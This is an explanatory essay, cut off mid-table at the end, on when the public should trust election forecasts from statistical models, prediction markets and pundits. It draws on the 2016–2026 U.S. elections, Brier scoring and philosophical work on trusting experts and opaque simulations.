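# When the public should trust an opaque quantitative forecast over a market or a pundit

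## How a model, a market and a pundit each arrive at a forecast

A probability forecast states the chance that an event will happen, such as 70%. Anyone with a smartphone can look up the hourly chance of rain, as Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) observe in *Forecasting*, and forecasters now publish similar numbers for elections. Election forecasts come mainly from models, markets and pundits. An election model is a statistical program that turns polls and background data into chances of winning. A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so people can read the price as a probability. A pundit is a commentator who predicts from personal judgment, usually without stated probabilities or a scored record. A forecast is opaque when its audience cannot trace how it was reached. Forecasts from all three sources are opaque in some way, as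 are those from AI systems.

Before the election of November 3, 2026, Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats in the United States Senate, and Democrats needed a net gain of four to win control. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, collected the final numbers. The model Morris built for the polling site FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a 79% chance of a majority, and Nate Silver's site, Silver Bulletin, gave them 82%. Prices on two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, implied about 76%. Commentators gave their forecasts in words. In late October, National Journal's *Hotline's Senate Power Rankings* (2026) described control of the chamber as "a coin flip". A day before the vote, the newsletter Sabato's Crystal Ball, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Favored to Capture House and Senate* (2026), judged Republicans to be "underdogs in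 the lion's share of key races".

The Economist's model also put the race at a coin flip. Democrats won the Senate, but that alone does not prove that 82% was a better forecast, since an event with a 50% chance happens half the time.

Whether the public should trust a model, market or pundit is a separate question from whether it does, and both need an answer. The case for trusting a forecaster rests on things like its record and incentives. Surveys and experiments can measure how much people actually trust it. People may trust a model less than it deserves and a confident commentator more.

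### The model

Modellers first estimate how many votes each candidate will get, and turn those estimates into chances of winning only at the end. FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin, which both published long accounts of their 2026 models, follow much the same order.

FiftyPlusOne's program starts with polls. Old polls predict less well than new ones, so the program cuts a poll's weight by about 3% for each day of its age early in the campaign, and by 14% a day in the final two weeks. Some polling firms produce results that are 1 to 4 points more favorable to one party, so the program estimates each firm's lean and corrects for it. Because a lean measured from a handful of polls may be chance, the program counts only n/(n+5) of the lean for a firm with n polls, which is half for five polls and over 90% for fifty. Polls that campaigns and partisan groups pay for overstate their own side by about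 2 points, and the program shifts them back and roughly halves their weight.

Most of the 435 House districts never get a public poll, which is one reason modellers add background data, or "fundamentals". *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) summarises a long line of research finding that, in presidential elections, the president's party tends to do better when growth is strong, when the president is popular and when the party is not seeking a third term in a row. For Congress, the best single predictor is how a seat voted compared with the country in the last two presidential elections. FiftyPlusOne adds incumbency, experience in office and money from individual donors. FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin also convert professional race ratings into numbers and include them. Silver Bulletin, for example, treats "Lean Democratic" as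 a Democratic lead of 6 points. By Election Day, a typical FiftyPlusOne House forecast is about half polls, 40% background data and 10% ratings.

The hardest step in building a model is estimating how much different races share the same polling error. Polls tend to miss in the same direction in many places. In 2016 and 2020 they understated Republican support nearly everywhere, and in 2012 and 2022 they understated Democratic support. Suppose a party needs to win just one of three races and has an 80% chance in each. If the races are independent, its chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the forecast is above 99%. If a single nationwide polling error decides all three, the forecast is 80%. Real elections lie somewhere between. The 2026 Senate forecast depended on the direction of the shared error. In remarks that appear in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026),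 Morris estimated that an error like those of the 2018 and 2022 midterms would leave Democrats with 54 seats, and an error like those of recent presidential years with 50, one short of a majority.

The program simulates the election, starting from the expected margin in every race and adding the same random national error to all of them. It then adds further random errors for each chamber, region, state, group of similar House districts and single race, and records who wins. The typical size of each error is based on how far the model missed when its makers ran it on past elections. Both sites run the simulation 40,000 times. If Democrats reach 51 seats in 31,600 of those runs, their forecast chance of a majority is 79%.

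That number is a win probability, the estimated chance that a side wins, and readers often confuse it with a share of the vote. A candidate with 60% of the vote has won a landslide. A candidate with a 60% chance of winning is in something close to a tied race. On September 1, 2020, The Economist's model had Joe Biden at 54% of the two-party vote and at 87% to win the presidency. Gelman and colleagues, some of whom built that model, show how the two fit together. Assume that Biden needed 51.7% of the national vote to carry the electoral college, and that the forecast's standard deviation (the typical size of its error) was 2 points. Then

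P(win) = Φ((0.54 − 0.517) / 0.02) = Φ(1.15) ≈ 0.875,

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Lower the expected vote by half a point, which is less than anyone can measure, and the chance drops to about 82%. Uncertainty matters as much as the lead does. By Silver Bulletin's reckoning, a candidate 3 points ahead wins 88% of the time if the margin of error is 5 points and 72% of the time if it is 10.

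### The market

A prediction market's forecast comes from trading. A contract on a Democratic Senate pays $1 if Democrats win the chamber and nothing if they do not. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects the contract to return 70 cents on average, so at a price of 60 cents they buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. People read the price at which buying and selling balance as the probability. During the 2026 campaign, Polymarket's *2026 Midterms* page showed a 60-cent contract on Democrats winning both chambers beside the words "There's a 60% chance". It is harder to establish whether a price really equals a probability.

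Reading market prices as probabilities requires a correction when the prices of all the outcomes add up to more than a dollar. On the eve of the 2020 election, PredictIt contracts on a Democratic and a Republican win in Wisconsin cost 70 and 33 cents, a total above a dollar because of the way the exchange charged fees. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) divided each price by the sum and got 68% for Biden. The Economist's model gave him 97% in Wisconsin on the same day, and he carried the state by fewer than 21,000 votes. Polymarket's prices for the four possible outcomes for the 2026 Congress added up to 105 cents, so the same correction turns its 60% into 57%.

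Models and markets also differ in the information they can use. A modeller chooses the inputs in advance, so news affects the forecast only once it has moved a poll or an economic statistic. A trader can act at once on a debate, a rumour or somebody else's model. FiftyPlusOne published its final forecast on the morning of the 2026 election and did not update it. Just before nine that evening, Eastern time, Austin (2026) reported in *Senate Basically a Done Deal, Prediction Markets Say* that traders were firmly convinced of a Democratic Senate. But traders can also follow the herd, overreact or try to manipulate the price, as Sethi and colleagues note, and a model is largely immune to these problems.

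### Commentators, raters and superforecasters

Human judgment covers at least three jobs, one of which is the commentator's job of arguing a case. In *Want to Know What Happens in November?* (September 2026), the political analyst Rachel Bitecofer based a midterm forecast on the advantage of being out of power. She argued that the party that does not hold the White House gains both from who turns out and from how they vote. Readers can follow and dispute this argument, which few could do with a simulation, but they cannot see how different facts would have changed the forecast.

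Race raters are more systematic. Organisations such as the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball rate every contest on a scale from safe for one party, through "leans" and "toss-up", to safe for the other. Cook's staff weigh a state's political makeup, the candidates' strengths and the national mood, and they interview candidates and campaign professionals, according to *Map shows 13 states where GOP dealt new blow* (Edwards, 2026). Those interviews can give them access to private polls that no modeller sees. But the ratings are vague. When *Four Rating Changes, Headlined by Alaska Senate Moving to Leans Democratic* (Coleman and Kondik, 2026) moved Alaska out of the toss-up column, readers learned the direction of the change but little about its size. Cook's late-October forecast that Democrats would gain two to six Senate seats was compatible with either party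 controlling the chamber, because Democrats needed four.

Labels such as "toss-up" can still be checked against results later. FiftyPlusOne did this with old ratings and found that raters had been slow to change them. Races they still called toss-ups 180 days before a midterm ended, on average, about 5 points in favour of the party out of the White House.

A superforecaster is a person selected for an unusually good scored record on many forecasting questions. The term comes from the tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran in the 2010s. Superforecasters also rely on judgment, but they attach a number to a resolvable question, one that will be settled by a stated date under stated rules, and their forecasts are scored. A newspaper columnist may reason just as well, but nobody can know that without scores.

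Models, markets and raters influence one another. Silver Bulletin worries that raters consult its forecasts before issuing the ratings its model uses, and FiftyPlusOne leaves market prices out of its model because traders already take such models into account. Agreement between a model, a market and a rater is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

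### Secrecy, complexity and unwritten reasons

An audience may be unable to trace a forecast because its makers keep the code or data secret, the method is too complex to follow, or nobody wrote the reasons down, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to fix, because the owner only has to publish. Silver Bulletin explains its model at length, but only in prose, so nobody could rebuild the program from the explanation. In August 2026 it showed its headline chances only to paying subscribers (Silver and McKown-Dawson, 2026, *FLIPR 2026 midterm election forecast*). Inside Elections (2026) published its projection of four to six Democratic gains for free but charged for the full analysis. In *ElectIt*, by contrast, the political scientists Ebanks, Katz and King made all their data, methods and procedures public.

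Publishing a model's method doesn't make it any simpler. FiftyPlusOne describes its forecasting system in detail, but the system includes a separate model trained on roughly 100,000 of the system's past errors, which hardly any voter could check. Complexity can also hide mistakes from a model's builders. In 2020 The Economist's model at one point gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Gelman and colleagues thought this was too high, so they investigated and found bugs in their code, along with other things to improve, after which the figure came down to 98%. A layperson has to hope that specialists keep doing this kind of checking.

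A pundit's forecast is opaque because the reasons behind it are unwritten. Sabato's Crystal Ball, on its *2026 House* page, called its own early view of the House race an "initial, gut-level assessment", which is candid but impossible to audit. Markets have the same problem on a larger scale, because the price is public but the reasons for it stay in the heads of thousands of traders. On November 8, 2020, the day after news organisations called the presidential election, PredictIt prices still implied only an 86% chance that Biden had won Arizona, even though the state had already been called for him. Sethi and colleagues attributed this partly to traders who were convinced that the results would be overturned. Nobody could have learned that from the price, which doesn't show whether inside knowledge or wishful thinking moved it.

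A publisher cannot release reasons that nobody has written down. An outsider can still compare the past forecasts of any model, market or pundit with what happened.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If more than 70% happen, the forecaster was underconfident, and if fewer happen, it was overconfident. When FiftyPlusOne tested its model on past elections, candidates with a 75% chance at midsummer won about 82% of the time, so the model was mildly underconfident.

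Checking calibration takes many events. Gelman and colleagues imagine ten independent events, each with a forecast of 70%. Anything from five to nine successes would be consistent with good calibration, so the test would reveal only large errors. Election forecasts are even harder to check because elections are rare and states can share the same polling error, so fifty state results are not fifty separate tests.

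The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the average squared gap between a probability forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

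Suppose it rains on 9 days of a 30-day month. One forecaster knows only that this is the usual rate and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. The penalty is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 for each wet day and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 for each dry day, so the forecaster's score, the average penalty, is (9 × 0.49 + 21 × 0.09) / 30 = 0.21. A colleague who studies the clouds forecasts 80% on ten days, eight of which are wet, and 5% on the other twenty, one of which is wet. The colleague's score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.9025 + 19 × 0.0025) / 30 = 0.085.

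Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first is useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella today, because a forecaster who always states the base rate (the general frequency of the event) never distinguishes one day from another. Morris writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would earn a Brier score of 0, but the first is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Only a forecaster who is certain every time and never wrong scores 0. The Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily, so a pundit who declares each day wet or dry and is right on 24 days out of 30 scores 6/30 = 0.20, hardly better than always stating the base rate.

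Easy questions can also make a forecaster's record look better than it is. FiftyPlusOne's model had the right winner in 96.2% of past House races from 2016 to 2024, but most House seats are never in doubt. In October 2026 Coleman and Kondik counted only 20 toss-ups among the 435 seats, and somebody who named each district's usual party would have been right in most of the others. A score is informative when compared with the score that rule would have earned on the same questions.

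## Election forecasts in dispute, 2016 to 2024

Most public arguments about forecasting start from a single election rather than a long record of scored forecasts. In the disputes that followed the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, people drew conclusions about models, markets or pundits that went well beyond what one result could support.

### 2016: how sure to be of Clinton

On the morning of November 8, 2016, the best-known forecasters all favored Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump, but they gave her different chances of winning. Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight gave her 71.4%, as Withnall (2016) reported in *Final forecast from Nate Silver's 538 ups Clinton's chances of victory*. The New York Times (2016) gave her 85% and compared her chance of losing to that of a professional kicker missing a 37-yard field goal. HuffPost (2016) gave her 98.2%, and the Princeton Election Consortium,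 run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, gave her 99%.

Betting prices were closer to FiveThirtyEight's number than to Princeton's. The Conversation's *The madness of crowds, polls and experts confirmed by Trump victory* (2016) recorded Clinton's chance of winning as 78% at bookmakers, 79% on PredictIt and 89% at PredictWise, a site that drew on betting markets. Sabato's Crystal Ball, which relied on expert judgment, forecast that Clinton would win by 322 electoral votes to 216 but gave no probability.

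In 2016, Clinton won the national vote by 2.1 points, but Trump won states worth 306 electoral votes. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) puts his combined margin in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin at 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

Since Clinton did not become president, each forecast's Brier score is the square of the chance it gave her.

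| Forecast | Chance for Clinton | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 71.4% | 0.51 |
| Bookmakers | 78% | 0.61 |
| PredictIt | 79% | 0.62 |
| The New York Times | 85% | 0.72 |
| PredictWise | 89% | 0.79 |
| HuffPost | 98.2% | 0.96 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 0.98 |

They all scored worse than a coin flip, as any forecaster does when a favorite loses. The scores also make the gap between 71% and 99% look modest, since 0.98 is less than twice 0.51. A more direct comparison asks how probable the actual result was under each forecast. Trump had a 29% chance if FiveThirtyEight was right and a 1% chance if Princeton was right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies a person's earlier odds by the ratio of the two:

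odds after = odds before × (0.29 / 0.01) = odds before × 29

A reader who found FiveThirtyEight's and Princeton's forecasts equally credible on the morning of the 2016 election should have favored FiveThirtyEight's by 29 to 1 by the end of the night, which is about 97% confidence. Even a reader who had favored Princeton's by 10 to 1 should have ended up favoring FiveThirtyEight's by almost 3 to 1.

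By the same arithmetic, Trump's win is weak evidence against FiveThirtyEight's 71% forecast for Clinton, because it was only 1.7 times as likely under a coin-flip forecast. A forecast that was certain of Trump would have given his win about 3.5 times the probability that FiveThirtyEight did, and 100 times the probability that Princeton did. Princeton's extra confidence would have gained it little if Clinton had won, since the result would have favored 99% over 71% by just 1.4 to 1.

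Wang and Silver were looking at much the same polls. They differed over how far all the polls could be wrong together. Wang boiled the race down to one quantity, the Meta-Margin, which is the number of points by which every poll would have to move in the same direction to make the race a perfect toss-up. Two days before the vote, Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability*, put it at 2.6 points in Clinton's favor. To turn that lead into a probability he used a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails than the usual one:

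P(win) = F(2.6 / σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the polls' shared error, and F is the share of the curve below a given point. Wang's program assumed an error of less than one point, which gives the front-runner a 98% or 99% chance of winning. An error of 1.1 points gives 95%, and an error of 5 points gives 68%, about the same as FiveThirtyEight's forecast at the time. But Wang could see no precedent for a miss that large against the front-runner.

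Wang came to think that 1.1 points was a more reasonable assumption for the shared error, but he left the site's calculation alone because he thought changing it so late "would not be kosher". On Election Day his *Final Projections 2016* therefore gave Clinton a 93% chance, while the site's headline figure stayed at 99%. Measured against 93%, FiveThirtyEight's advantage falls from a factor of 29 to about 4, so much of the case against Princeton depends on a single input. The next day, in *Looking ahead* (2016), Wang wrote that he had misjudged the shared error by a factor of five.

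HuffPost had made a similar mistake. Its forecast page gave Clinton a 99.4% chance of winning Wisconsin, 99.3% for Pennsylvania and 99.2% for Michigan, before allowing for national trends. If those chances had been right and the state results independent, she would have lost all three about once in three million elections.

Just before the vote, Ryan Grim of HuffPost attacked Silver for giving Trump as much as a 35% chance. Grim considered it punditry to adjust the polls before using them, as Silver did. He also argued that for Trump to win, all the polls would have to be off by about 3 points in his favor at once, when an error was just as likely to favor Clinton. That is true, but it does not justify HuffPost's 98% forecast for Clinton. If polls miss by 3 points or more in one election out of five, and half of those misses help the candidate who is behind, that candidate still has a 10%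 chance, five times the chance HuffPost gave Trump.

After the 2016 election, many commentators condemned the whole field. Quanta Magazine (2016) wrote that the election had "made a mockery" of the modelers, and The Conversation wrote of the madness of crowds, polls and experts. Yet The Conversation's own history of betting odds is evidence against that judgment. Only two clear favorites had lost since 1868, Thomas Dewey in 1948 and Clinton in 2016. A favorite at 78% should lose more than one time in five, so about four upsets would have been normal even if only twenty of those elections had such a favorite.

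Kennedy and colleagues, in a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), found that the 2016 national polls were among the most accurate since 1936. Polls in the Upper Midwest did badly, partly because many voters decided late. In Wisconsin, about 13% of voters decided in the last week, and they favored Trump by nearly 30 points. Many pollsters also did not correct for college graduates, who leaned toward Clinton, being more likely to answer surveys. Chance's *Epic Fail?* argued that the published polls, properly understood, had shown something close to a dead heat. If so, the near-certainty came from how some forecasters used the polls.

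Neither combining many sources nor relying on expert judgment helped. PollyVote averaged 20 sources, including polls, models, markets and experts, and also arrived at 99%, according to Decision Science News' *4:1 longshot Trump wins election*. Sabato's team admitted at the Center for Politics that readers had warned them for months about a hidden Trump vote: "We didn't believe it, and we were wrong." Their forecast included no probability, so nobody can measure how wrong it was.

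BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) scored the forecasts state by state. Wang picked the most winners, in 46 states and the District of Columbia, compared with 45 states for FiveThirtyEight and nearly everyone else. FiveThirtyEight had the best Brier score, while HuffPost and Daily Kos had the worst because both had been almost certain that Clinton would win Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. A count of correct calls treats a 51% favorite and a 99% favorite alike, so it cannot detect overconfidence, the most important mistake that year. In the Senate races, either FiveThirtyEight or The New York Times came first, depending on the scoring rule.

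HuffPost's forecaster, Natalie Jackson, later turned against election forecasting. Writing for the Center for Politics in 2020, she recalled that the model gave Clinton an 84% chance of winning in early October 2016 and rose to 98%, even while some polls showed the race getting closer. She had refused to add any source of error that she thought subjective, so the model's main allowance for uncertainty was the number of days left, which fell to zero. She concluded that marketing such forecasts to the general public was "at best a disservice to the audience". She argued that nobody can fully measure the error in a poll of future voters, because that population does not exist yet, and that most people cannot interpret the probabilities from a complex model. She also worried that overconfident forecasts might keep some people from voting.

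Jackson's first argument explains why 98% was too high, but it does not show that every forecast must fail. Silver faced the same unmeasurable error but guessed that it could be larger. Her experience is evidence against refusing to guess at that error. Her other argument is about readers, and no election result can test it.

### 2020: the right winner and a large miss

On the eve of the 2020 election, The Economist gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him 89%, according to Fox 5 New York's *Election Forecasts* (2020). Betting markets gave Trump a better chance than these forecasts did. On Election Day, his chance was as high as 40% on PredictIt and stood at 33% on the British exchange Betfair, Every reported.

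VOA reported that all 66 surveys from the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign correctly showed Biden winning, but that polls had overstated his margin over Trump by 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 points in the states. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022) found that the error in national polls was larger than in 2016 and the largest in 40 years.

Fortune (2020) calculated that FiveThirtyEight's errors were about as big in 2020 as in 2016, though it got two states wrong instead of five, mostly because Biden's lead was larger than Clinton's. Silver's explanation, reported in The Conversation (2020), was that Trump needed only a normal polling error to win in 2016 but a bigger one in 2020.

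The Brier scores on the presidency reward the boldest forecast:

- The Economist (97%): 0.001
- FiveThirtyEight (89%): 0.012
- Betfair (67%): 0.11
- PredictIt (60%): 0.16

Fortune found that The Economist's 2020 model had missed the margin in the battleground states by an average of 4.5 points. Biden won Wisconsin by 0.6 points, and Arizona and Georgia by less. A further national shift of one point toward Trump would have given him all three states and tied the electoral college at 269 votes each.

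Defenders of the models could cite Biden's win in 2020 and critics could cite the vote margins, which are better evidence. Biden's win was 1.6 times as likely under The Economist's forecast as under PredictIt's price, and only 1.09 times as likely as under FiveThirtyEight's forecast. An expected result separates forecasts far less than an upset does. Margins are more informative because a model predicts one for every state, so anyone can see how far and in which direction it missed. Trump beat FiveThirtyEight's forecast in all 14 battleground states. These misses were not independent, but a record of only winners and losers omits them.

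Sethi and colleagues compared PredictIt's state contracts with The Economist's model over seven months and found that the market was more accurate early in the campaign and less accurate as the vote approached. The market's record was therefore mixed, although traders who had given Trump a 40% chance could feel that the close result proved them right.

### 2024: a forecast without a result

By 2024 Silver had left FiveThirtyEight and taken his model with him. ABC News, which owned the site, had hired G. Elliott Morris to build a new one. The new model's forecast hardly changed after Biden's poor debate performance on June 27, and in July it gave him about an even chance of re-election although he was behind in the polls. The Economist's model gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning, and Silver's gave him about 70%. Critics, including Silver, said that FiveThirtyEight's model was broken.

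Much of the disagreement was about how far polls can move between July and November. Jimmy Carter led by about 30 points at one stage in 1976 and barely won. A modeler who expects swings like that will keep the forecast near 50% in midsummer, while one who thinks polarized voters seldom change their minds will trust a small lead. Either assumption is defensible. FiveThirtyEight had a harder time explaining why its Wisconsin forecast was better for Biden than either the polls or the background data that went into it, which it attributed to patterns in similar states.

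Biden withdrew on July 21, so the forecast cannot be scored against a result. The critics may well have been right, but their case has to rest on how the model worked. The models could not anticipate the withdrawal, but traders did, long before it happened, while Biden was still ruling it out, as the economist Rajiv Sethi points out in Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling*. Sethi thinks markets are especially useful when history is a poor guide.

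The final forecast models gave Donald Trump and Kamala Harris almost equal chances of winning. Harris won 40,012 of Silver's 80,000 simulations. Polymarket's price implied a 58% chance of a Trump win.

The historian Allan Lichtman predicted a Harris win in 2024. He uses 13 true-or-false "keys" about matters such as the economy, scandal and foreign policy, and if six or more are false, he predicts that the party in the White House will lose. This rule is more explicit than most punditry, but some keys call for personal judgment, such as whether a candidate is charismatic, and the method gives no probability. Its record is also disputed. Lichtman counts 2016 as a success because he predicted that Trump would win, while critics reply that he had presented the keys as a forecast of the popular vote, which Trump lost.

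Trump won by 312 electoral votes to 226 and took all seven swing states. Lichtman's keys had wrongly predicted a Harris win, but one miss does not make them worthless, since a method that is right 85% of the time will also fail in some years. Many people also concluded that markets had beaten models, but the result was only weak evidence for that. Polymarket gave Trump a 58% chance and Silver gave him 50%, for Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.25 (lower is better). Trump's win was therefore only 1.16 times as likely under Polymarket's forecast as under Silver's. Someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should have become about 54% confident that Polymarket's was the better forecast.

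The size of Trump's 2024 win misled people too. Undark described the poll-based forecasters as "pretty off point" because most had suggested a very close race, but a 50% chance of winning is compatible with a sweep by either side. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found that late polls overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points. When polls show seven states nearly tied, an error of that size in the same direction in each state can mean that one candidate wins them all.

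Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) tested models against the market by checking whether a trader who bet on a model's forecasts would have made money. None of the models beat the market on the main contract, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. According to Undark's account of the research, Polymarket did particularly poorly on congressional races, partly because fewer people traded on them. Silver, the best-known modeler, had a stake in Polymarket, the best-known market, because he had joined it as an adviser in 2024.

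### The trader behind part of Polymarket's price

During October 2024, Trump's chance on Polymarket rose from about even to above 60% while the models' forecasts hardly changed. Much of the money came from a few accounts that turned out to belong to one person, a Frenchman known as Théo, who staked more than $30 million. Some people suspected the bets were meant to make Trump look like a winner. Polymarket said it had investigated and found no sign of manipulation.

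Théo told The Wall Street Journal that he thought polls were missing Trump supporters and that he had paid for his own surveys. Respondents were asked whom they expected their neighbors to vote for, because he hoped some would be more candid about their neighbors than about themselves. He won tens of millions of dollars.

Advocates of prediction markets can fairly call this a success, because a trader had an incentive to gather private information and the price moved toward the truth. But in 2012, according to Undark, a single unknown trader on another market, Intrade, placed a third of the bets on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million in two weeks. Before the votes were counted, the two cases looked much alike to outsiders. A market gives more weight to people with more money, who are not necessarily better informed.

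ABC News closed FiveThirtyEight in March 2025, during wider cuts at its parent company, Disney. A media company's budget is not evidence of how well calibrated its forecasts were, though some people took the closure as a verdict on forecasting. The closure did make calibration harder to check, because the site's old forecast pages went offline. Anyone who wants its final number for 2016 now has to find a newspaper or an archive that copied it.

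### Why these three elections

Each of these elections is a single draw, and the three are not a random sample, because people remember them for what seemed to go wrong. In 2012 FiveThirtyEight picked the winner in all fifty states, and that success prompted no formal review. BuzzFeed News found that even the most accurate state forecasts of 2016 scored worse than any of the high-profile forecasts of 2012. The 2016 forecasts did worse because that election had more surprises, not because forecasters had become less skilled.

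AAPOR found that polls overstated Democratic margins by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. This apparent pattern would occur by chance one time in four if each miss were equally likely to favor either party. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms the average error was less than a point, and in 2022 the polls overstated Republican margins.

Pundits who turn out to be right also get more attention afterward than the others. The filmmaker Michael Moore became famous as a forecaster for predicting in the summer of 2016 that Trump would win, but with hundreds of commentators making predictions, somebody was bound to be right.

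If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives the favorite a 90% chance before each of thirty elections, about three of those favorites will lose. If journalists write at length only about those three, people who know the forecaster from the news will think it is always wrong.

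## What can justify trust in a forecast whose workings are hidden

Someone who reads that a candidate has an 80% chance of winning usually cannot check the number, and a single election is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Philosophers have asked when such a reader still has good reason to believe an expert or a machine. Most of their answers rely on the track record, meaning a forecaster's scored results on past questions, so they depend on how much a track record can show.

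### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up a problem that goes back to Plato. Two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, and the listener knows too little to judge the question directly. An earlier philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thought a novice could do better than that, and he listed five kinds of evidence to use:

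- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use, because only a specialist can tell whether most of the premises are true. But a novice can notice when one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of greater knowledge, but he warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Judging by debate also favors pundits, who argue in plain words on television, over models, whose written methods few people read.

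Counting the experts who agree can overstate the evidence for their view. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first one is right than when the first one is wrong. Suppose a model picks the winner 80% of the time. Someone with no prior view should give its pick odds of 4 to 1 in favor. If an equally good forecaster working independently makes the same pick, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if a columnist repeats the model's pick nine times out of ten whether or not it is right, the columnist's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, which leaves them at 4 to 1, and adding more such columnists would not change them. Election forecasters, who influence one another, fall somewhere between these cases.

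Credentials have a similar weakness, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods those experts already accept. An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Outsiders have a much harder time spotting a bias that a whole field shares.

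Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see the answer. A novice who watches someone get such questions right again and again can infer that the person knows something, without learning how. Goldman added that luck is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer when a question has a huge number of possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the moon. A presidential election has only two plausible answers, so luck is a much likelier explanation for a correct forecast.

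A skeptic can reply that using these criteria well takes some expertise. For instance, judging whether two forecasters are independent requires knowing roughly how each one works. Goldman did not claim to have solved this problem, and he admitted that a novice will often be unable to find out an expert's record at all.

### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

Goldman's experts can explain themselves to other experts, but no one can follow every part of a computer simulation. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of it that matters for justifying the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. No one could go through every step of 40,000 simulated elections, so that part of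 a forecast is essentially opaque even to its programmer. In his earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys also counted as opaque cases in which no explicit algorithm connects inputs to outputs, which describes a pundit's hunch fairly well.

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that people can be justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation even though they cannot follow it. If people had to check every step first, nobody could believe a weather forecast. The argument builds on another of Goldman's ideas, process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

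Durán and Formanek add to Goldman's theory the requirement that people have reasons for thinking the process reliable, and they describe four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation, which test whether the program computes what its makers intended and whether its output matches the world. The second is robustness, or whether models built in different ways give the same answer. For example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill. The other two are the past successes and failures of the techniques, and the judgment of experts, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

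Each of these grounds needs its own support, since a test can be as faulty as the thing it tests. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot tell where this need for further support ends. They also concede that climate science, where validation data are scarce, has to rely more on expert judgment. Much the same is true of presidential elections, which also provide little validation data. Robustness helps less in elections than it did with the epidemic, because models that use the same polls will agree even when the polls are wrong.

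The theory is also hard to apply to probabilities. We can judge each cup an espresso machine makes, but an election result doesn't make a 70% forecast true or false. A reliable forecaster has to be well calibrated and able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and it takes many forecasts to establish both.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, distinguishes trustworthiness from trust. A person or institution is trustworthy if they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, while trust is what other people give them, which can be too much or too little. O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, and that raising the general level of trust is no use if some of it goes to those who do not deserve it. A polished website can raise trust in a forecast without making it more reliable, so people need evidence that they would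 not expect to see from a bad forecaster, which a track record seems to offer.

### How long a track record has to be

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many presidential elections it would take for a good forecaster to stand out. They began with an easy case, comparing a forecaster who picks the winner with some fixed probability to a pundit who flips a coin, and asked how many elections must pass before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more of them correctly. They assumed that elections are independent and that the forecaster's skill never changes, and both assumptions make the test quicker than it would be in reality.

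| How often the forecaster picks the winner | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
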